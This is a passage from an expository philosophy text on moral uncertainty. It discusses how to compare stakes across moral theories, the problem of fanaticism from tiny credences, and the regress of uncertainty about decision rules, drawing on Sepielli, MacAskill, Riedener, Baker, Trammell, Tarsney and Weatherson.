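Sepielli's new proposal is that the comparison already existed. He imagines a university student who has never thought seriously about factory farming. She learns about its methods, or hears the arguments against it, and starts to think that it might be as bad as cruelty to humans. Some of her credence moves from Theory 1 to Theory 2. She now thinks that factory farming may be terrible. It would be strange if she concluded instead that cruelty to humans may be less serious than she had supposed.

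With the numbers above, cruelty to humans is worse than buying the alternative by 20 on both of the student's theories. Multiplying Theory 1's values by ten raises the difference to 200 on Theory 1 but leaves it at 20 on Theory 2. To get the +7, she would have to believe that cruelty to humans is ten times less serious if factory farming is just as bad than if it isn't. She doesn't believe this, so her two theories are not the ones in the second row of the table. "Theory 1" and "Theory 2" are incomplete descriptions that fit many pairs of theories. The student is uncertain between the two theories in one particular pair, which Sepielli calls Pair #1, and how the gaps compare is part of that pair's structure.

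Sepielli suggests two reasons why philosophers have missed this. They generalise from harder cases, where comparison may be impossible. Also, people usually consider theories one at a time, to accept or reject them, so how one theory's gaps compare with another's makes no practical difference.

The proposal answers the claim that comparisons are meaningless, since the student's thought plainly makes sense and includes a comparison. But it does not show that her comparison is the right one. Another student might have the stretched pair in mind, and Sepielli's only objection to that student is that the change of view would be "odd". The proposal also fits awkwardly with his account of probability, on which the probability of a moral claim does not depend on what anyone believes. If so, it shouldn't matter which pair the student has in mind. We need to know how probable each version of each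 theory is, which is the original problem in a new form.

Makins relies on the person's own attitudes more openly, by asking how much they would desire an option if they supposed a given theory were true. The comparison is easy because one person's desires can all go on one scale. But the stakes then seem to depend on what the person wants, so someone who would be unmoved by animal suffering even if it mattered enormously would have little reason to avoid the meat.

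### Evidence for one scale over another

MacAskill and colleagues accept that each stretched version is a separate theory. They argue that all moral theories use one universal scale of choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. They compare choiceworthiness to mass. It seems to make sense that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, even though every object would still balance against the same things. They think everything could likewise have mattered twice as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups this view with Jennifer Carr's 2020 paper *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, and describes both as turning doubt between theories into doubt about where each option falls on a single scale.

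It is hard to see what evidence could favour one of two theories that rank every possible act the same way. Riedener doubts that such theories differ. Suppose one person is devastated by small misfortunes and even more so by large ones, while another reacts to everything more mildly but in the same proportions. Riedener thinks the first person is simply more emotional, and neither is mistaken about value.

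MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person's reasons for changing her mind can favour one scale over another. In one of their cases, Ursula thinks that wrongful acts are ten times as bad as wrongful omissions, and then comes to think that they are equally bad. She may have decided that letting people die is much worse than she had realised, and then horror at her past conduct would be fitting. Or she may have decided that killing is less bad than she had thought, and then she might blame killers less. The ranking is the same either way, but she can usually tell from her reasons for the change which of the two she should believe.

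Riedener turns this into general rules of evidence. Other things being equal, people should prefer simpler sets of beliefs, change their minds as little as possible, and prefer beliefs that fit their explanation of how they went wrong before. These rules give Sepielli the reason he lacked for why the student should have Pair #1 in mind. She has learned something about farms but nothing about cruelty to humans, so she should keep her view of it. A lifelong campaigner against factory farming who began to have doubts would end up with the same pair for the same reason.

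In other cases the starting point makes a difference. Riedener imagines someone who has always thought that only pleasure matters and now takes seriously a theory on which the only things that matter are keeping promises, helping others, not lying and the like. The simplest comparison gives helping others the same value on both theories. But if lying is far worse than failing to help, this person must then accept that they may have been hugely wrong about lying, so under the rule against large changes they should scale down all the new theory's values. If they think they overvalued kindness because they received little of it as a child, they should scale down the value of helping instead. Riedener accepts that the right comparison can differ from person to person and will often be only rough. That seems reasonable, but Sepielli would find it hard to accept, because he wants probabilities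 that do not depend on the individual.

### Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics

The student's case is easy because her theories differ on only one question. Sepielli admits that in many other cases comparison is impossible, or too rough to be useful. Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example of Hedden's in which someone is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and can raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the total view determines the choice unless the person is about 12 billion times as confident in the average view. Other exchange rates only change the population size at which one view starts to overwhelm the other.

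Kantian ethics raises a further problem, which Tarsney calls the structural diversity of moral theories. Kantians ask whether an act violates the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme moral law, but they don't claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. If a theory has no measure of how much worse one act is than another, we can't compare the size of that difference with its size on utilitarianism.

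Several philosophers, including MacAskill and Tarsney, have borrowed methods from voting theory to handle moral theories that only rank options. The Borda count, for instance, scores an option by how many others it beats. But in a choice between two options, it again favours the option with more credence behind it, so the shopper buys the meat. Such methods make a decision possible, but they don't measure how much is at stake on each theory.

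Some comparisons between very different theories still seem obvious. Riedener imagines having 99% credence that only pleasure matters and 1% that only beauty does. It seems clearly better to spare a million people lives of torture than to save a small sketch by Paul Klee. But My Favourite Theory gives the same answer without comparing stakes across theories, so the example is weaker than it looks. It would be more telling with 49% credence in the pleasure view and 51% in the beauty view, and many people would still choose to prevent the torture.

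Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, is more pessimistic. From what he considers very minimal ways of defining a moral theory, he proves that expected choiceworthiness is undefined and that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must give pathological results. The second result matters more for uncertaintism because it means that giving up expected value would not solve the problem.

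### When a tiny credence decides

If stretched theories are separate theories, a person can have some credence in each of them. Suppose the shopper is almost certain of Theory 1 but has a credence of 0.00001 in a version of Theory 2 stretched a millionfold, on which buying the meat is worse than buying the alternative by 20 million. That version contributes −200 to the expected value of buying, against about +1 from Theory 1. A credence of 0.001 in a millionfold stretch of Theory 1 would contribute +1,000, giving buying the higher expected value again. If the shopper's credence only halves each time the scale doubles, every further version adds as much as the one before, and the sum does not converge.

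MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is a problem for decision theory in general. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility threatened to outweigh everything else in the calculation, but this was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad. MacAskill and colleagues expect that the best way of handling tiny chances of physical disaster will also work for tiny credences in moral theories.

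Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the solutions will carry over. One is to ignore possibilities that we know to be false, such as that a mugger will deliver astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet. But a stretched theory gives the same verdicts as the original, for the same reasons, and is no more complicated, so Baker thinks we can't know that every such theory is false. Riedener's rules count against a millionfold stretch, since it would be an enormous change of mind, but they can only make it very improbable, not rule it out.

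Another solution is to cap how much any outcome can count. Baker shows that a cap can stop a theory with a credence of 0.00001 from dominating the decision, but also that it hides real differences in what is at stake. If 100,000 units are at stake on a theory with credence 0.49 and 10,000 on a theory with credence 0.51, both amounts count as about 100 under the cap he tries, so the smaller amount outweighs the larger because its theory has the higher credence.

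Equalising the variance of theories also avoids domination, but Baker thinks its implications are too implausible. He imagines someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the global poor and to Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put much more time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, but once the theories are normalised, they have just as much reason to bowl. Baker concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness is significantly less plausible than its non-fanatical rivals. Sepielli's uncertaintist could use a different rule, but it would have to let a one-in-ten chance of a grave wrong outweigh a slight rise in farm wages without letting a one-in-100,000 chance of an astronomically worse wrong decide everything.

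## Choosing when the decision rule itself is uncertain

The shopper who is unsure about factory-farmed meat can settle her credences, put her moral theories on one scale and still not know which decision rule to apply. She should buy the meat if My Favourite Theory is the right rule, since she thinks buying it is probably fine, but not if she ought to maximise expected value, since buying it may be terrible. She might look for a further rule for what to do when unsure between rules, but she can doubt that one too, and any rule for dealing with that doubt. This is higher-order normative uncertainty, and she may never reach a rule she is sure of.

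### Rules for blame and rules for guidance

Sepielli argues that whether we need further rules for handling uncertainty about a decision rule depends on why we wanted the rule. If we wanted it to determine who deserves blame, one level of rules may be enough. Alexander Guerrero's rule "Don't Know, Don't Kill" makes people blameworthy for killing something that might have moral status. Someone who breaks this rule may deserve blame however unsure they were that it was correct. Medina's Probabilism could work the same way.

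Sepielli puts this tentatively, with reason. He holds that the probability of ordinary moral claims affects blame, so he would need to explain why the probability of Guerrero's rule does not.

Sepielli is mainly concerned with guidance, where he sees no such stopping point. He thinks we cannot guide ourselves directly by a rule while we are consciously unsure of it. The shopper needed a rule for moral uncertainty because she was unsure which moral theory was true and so could not guide herself by it. If she is also unsure of that rule, she needs another for the same reason.

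### Different verdicts at different levels

Suppose that maximising expected value is in fact the right response to moral uncertainty, so the shopper should leave the meat. Suppose also that the right response to uncertainty about decision rules is to follow the most probable one. Since she has a credence of 0.8 in My Favourite Theory, she should then buy the meat. The coherence problem is that there seem to be two answers to the ordinary question of what is subjectively right for her to do.

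Sepielli accepts that each level has its own verdict, and he doesn't try to combine them or let the higher level overrule the lower. But he argues that the shopper will never experience a conflict between them. If she is certain of a rule for moral uncertainty, she can act on it and doesn't need a higher one. If she is uncertain, she can't guide herself by any of the rules at that level, so only a higher rule can guide her.

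Sepielli had defended this view in his 2014 paper, which he introduced as partly about people who have worked out their own answer to moral uncertainty and got it wrong. In 2017 he added a reason for leaving the verdicts separate, drawn from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that we should put two kinds of value on a common scale only if we have a practical need to. Someone who never faces a conflict between levels has no such need.

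Jill, the doctor with three drugs, looks like a counterexample, since she knows that the drug she should prescribe is not the best one. A natural answer is that knowing this does not incline her towards either of the other drugs, because she can't tell which is the cure.

The reply is less satisfying for anyone giving advice. A friend who knows the correct rule at both levels can see that the shopper's two verdicts differ. If the friend tells her which rules are correct and she isn't convinced, the friend still has two verdicts and, on Sepielli's view, no overall answer to give her.

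### Doubt all the way up

The guidance problem is worse. If the shopper is unsure at every level, she has to take a leap of faith, and the rules for moral uncertainty will have helped her no more than the moral theories she was unsure about.

One response to the regress is that most doubts don't require a rule. In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, a 2014 essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which involves a feeling of directionlessness, from the kind we have about anything we wouldn't bet our lives on. He is uncertain about the strings of a guitar only in the second way, so he can just play a chord, whereas on a banjo he has to try. Since people need rules only for conscious uncertainty, the regress stops when the feeling of directionlessness goes away.

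But a doubt can fade without being resolved. As Tarsney (2024) points out in *Metanormative Regress*, Sepielli himself concedes that the distinction explains how people manage to act but not how they can avoid being morally reckless. Sepielli's fallback is that a leap is less reckless when made at a higher order of uncertainty.

Another solution is to let people act on a rule once they are nearly sure of it, but the asteroid case counts against this. If a great deal is at stake under a rule the shopper thinks unlikely, being nearly sure of a rival rule doesn't obviously entitle her to ignore the unlikely one.

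The chapter instead relies on convergence, the possibility that the rules will come to agree about what the shopper should do even if she never becomes sure of a rule. Sepielli writes that his 2017 paper shows this to be likely, but the paper only gives an illustration and calls the result plausible. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, notes that the 2014 paper only expressed a suspicion that each step up would eliminate some options.

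In the 2017 illustration, Sepielli is slightly more confident in a moral theory that favours option A, but more is at stake according to a theory that favours option B. Following the more probable theory means doing A, while hedging (taking the stakes into account) means doing B. He is far more confident that he should hedge than that he should follow the more probable theory. To choose between these two rules, he can follow the more probable one, which is hedging, and so do B. Or he can hedge between the rules, which also leads to B if about as much is at stake under each.

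The last step depends on that condition. Suppose his credence in hedging is 0.8, a figure the paper doesn't give. Sepielli scores the favoured option 10 and the other −10 under each rule, so B has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and A has −6. If the stakes under the less probable rule were more than four times as large, hedging would favour A, and the two higher rules would disagree. Sepielli says there are good reasons to treat the stakes as equal, but he doesn't give them.

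Sepielli also admits that convergence is harder with more options and more rules. He answers that people tend to think of their options in broad terms, such as "eat meat" and "don't eat meat". That is probably true of most shoppers, but it would be strange if someone lost guidance by thinking more carefully.

His other reply, which is more modest and easier to accept, is that the rules may never all rank the same option best but may still all rank some options above the rest. A shopper might be sure that beans and tofu are both better than any of the meat, without having a rule for choosing between them. If she buys the beans, she has taken a leap in preferring them to tofu but not to steak. This doesn't help when there are only two options and the rules rank them differently, as they do when she must choose between the meat and a single alternative.

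### When the scores converge

Rules can agree about an option while doubt about the rules remains. For example, suppose an option scores 10 under one rule for moral uncertainty and 2 under another. Every higher level also has two rules, each of which takes a weighted average of the two scores from the level below. The hopeful rule weights the higher score at 0.7 and the lower score at 0.3, while the cautious rule reverses these weights.

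| Level | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for moral uncertainty | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| One level up | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Two levels up | 0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 6.64 | 0.3 × 7.6 + 0.7 × 4.4 = 5.36 | 1.28 |

The gap shrinks by 60% at each step, and both scores approach 6. If the only alternative scores 5 under every rule, the choice is settled two levels up, where both scores are above 5. If the alternative scores exactly 6, no finite number of steps will settle the choice, because one score is always above 6 and the other below. We can still prove that the options tie. Trammell uses a similar case to show that going up a few levels does not always settle the choice.

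The example fails if the higher rules are "take the highest score from the level below" and "take the lowest", because the scores then stay at 10 and 2 at every level. The example also assumes that a 10 under one rule and a 2 under another are on a common scale, so comparing rules raises the same problem as comparing moral theories.

Trammell proves that an option's score must converge on a single number under these conditions:

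- The person has some credence in only finitely many rules, and each rule gives every option a score on one common scale.
- The score under a higher rule lies strictly between the lowest and highest scores below it, unless those are equal.
- Small changes in the scores below make only small changes to the scores above.
- The correct rule is the same at every level.

"Take the highest" and "take the lowest" violate the second condition. Without the last two conditions, the gap could keep shrinking for ever and never close. This could happen in the example if the weights moved towards 1 and 0 quickly enough at higher levels. Trammell also proves a version without those two conditions, but it requires the levels to continue beyond every finite number.

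Trammell gets the common scale by defining an option's score under a rule as how choiceworthy the option would be for someone who knew that the rule was correct. This rules out an example of MacAskill's in which rescaling the scores after each step makes two options alternate forever as the better one. The definition won't persuade anyone who thinks that some rules only pick out an option and don't measure how much better it is.

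Even a small credence in a rule like "take the lowest" can have absurd results. In one of Trammell's cases, an act has a 0.99 chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01 chance of being worth 0, and the alternative is worth 0.0001 for certain. At every level, the person has a credence of 0.99 in maximising expected value and 0.01 in judging acts by their worst case. Each level multiplies the first act's expected score by 0.99, so after a little over 900 levels it falls below 0.0001, and the nearly worthless alternative scores higher.

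Trammell admits he can't completely exclude such rules. Tarsney adds that My Favourite Theory violates the second condition, that many moral theories don't supply the required scores, and that an ideal reasoner should probably have some credence in infinitely many rules. The convergence result shows that doubt at every level need not make guidance impossible, but it covers few of the people Sepielli wants to help. They would have to be certain of the conditions, and doubt about those could restart the regress.

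### Does factual uncertainty lead to the same regress?

Sepielli argues that the regress also arises for people who weigh only factual doubts, though critics sometimes present it as a problem that uncertaintists bring on themselves by giving weight to moral doubt. People can be unsure of the rule for acting under factual doubt too. They may not know whether to maximise expected value or be more cautious, and then they need a rule for that doubt. Trammell starts from uncertainty between expected utility theory and Lara Buchak's alternative, which allows for attitudes to risk. This supports Sepielli because it involves no moral doubt.

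Weatherson thinks the regress undermines the demand for guidance itself. In his example, someone has credences of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in three moral theories, on which negative values mean that an act is wrong. The act that is in fact right seems horrible to her, which leaves three others:

| Option | Theory X (0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
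| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson prints −2 as the expected value of D, but this does not affect the ranking.)

She reads Lockhart, who favours the act most likely to be permissible, which is B. Then she reads Sepielli, who favours the act with the highest expected value, which is D. She can't decide between them, so she adopts the rule of avoiding any act that a plausible rule ranks last. That eliminates B and D, so she does C, which neither philosopher would recommend.

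Weatherson concludes that any theorist must at some point judge people by a standard those people may sincerely reject, so "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". He would prefer that standard to be about what is really valuable rather than about a technical question concerning uncertainty.

Weatherson's regress argument succeeds against anyone who promises guidance to everybody. It doesn't refute uncertaintism, because many people who doubt whether eating meat is wrong have no conscious doubts about how to handle risk, and a rule can guide them. But Sepielli's parity argument doesn't refute Weatherson either. If Carla, who may have arsenic in her bottle, is unsure how cautious to be, Weatherson can only tell her to follow the correct rule. This is no more helpful than telling Martha to do the right thing about steak, but he never claimed that a moral theory must be helpful in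 that way. The parity argument does work against people who want guidance about factual risks but use the regress to reject guidance about moral ones.

In a review of Weatherson's 2019 book *Normative Externalism*, Russell (2020) sets out a related dilemma from the book. If following one's own principles matters most, then Robespierre did what mattered most when he followed his during the Terror. If following the principles that the evidence really supports matters most, then the standard is external after all. Russell objects that there is a middle way, making a good-faith effort to do one's best with the evidence one has and should have. This is a sensible test for blame, and Robespierre plausibly fails it. But someone who doesn't know which decision rule to use doesn't yet know what doing her best would be.

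### One rule that binds everyone

Tarsney agrees with Weatherson that some rule must apply to people who doubt it, but denies that it has to be a moral one. He imagines someone who can reason without limit but has no special insight into moral truths. She should have at least a little doubt, at every level, about whether any given option is permissible. If a rule applied to her only once she had resolved her doubts about it, none of her choices could be rational, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

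He also argues that any general account of rationality has to cover people who reject it, since otherwise nobody could be wrong about what is rational. Suppose a rule applied only to people who were at least 50% confident that it required something of them. Someone who was 47% confident could then infer that the rule certainly required nothing of them, and this inference is suspicious.

Tarsney exempts only the enkratic principle from doubt. In its simplest form, it says that rationality requires people to do what they believe they objectively ought to do. For people who are unsure what they ought to do, he extends it to a requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This requirement applies to them whatever they believe about rationality, so the regress ends with the rule for moral uncertainty.

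Stopping there is not arbitrary if, as Tarsney thinks, rationality means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about objective reasons. The shopper's views about animals and farm wages are beliefs of this kind. Her view that My Favourite Theory is the right decision rule is a belief about rationality, and it gives her no further reason to buy the meat. Even if she is certain of My Favourite Theory, it is rational for her not to buy the meat, because not buying it has the higher expected value.

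Tarsney thus concedes that people can be subject to a rule they sincerely reject, which is much of what externalists wanted. But he does not concede that the true moral theory determines what it is rational to do. On his view, the shopper's doubts about animals still count in full, and Heloise should still open the angel's box.

This settles which choice is rational, but it does not solve Sepielli's guidance problem. If Sepielli is right about what guidance requires, a shopper who is consciously unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness still can't guide herself by that rule. But she is better off than Martha is under Weatherson's view, because she needs only her own credences and a common scale to apply Tarsney's rule, whereas Martha would need to know whether eating meat is wrong.

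Tarsney also does not commit to an exact form of the rule. He uses expected choiceworthiness as a familiar example, but is inclined towards a version that rules out an option only if another is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Suppose leaving the meat has a value of 0 on both of the shopper's theories. Buying it (+1 or −20) is more likely to reach +1, but leaving it is more likely to reach at least 0, so on those figures alone this version permits her to do either. Tarsney expects the two versions to agree closely in normal circumstances, where people are uncertain about many other things.
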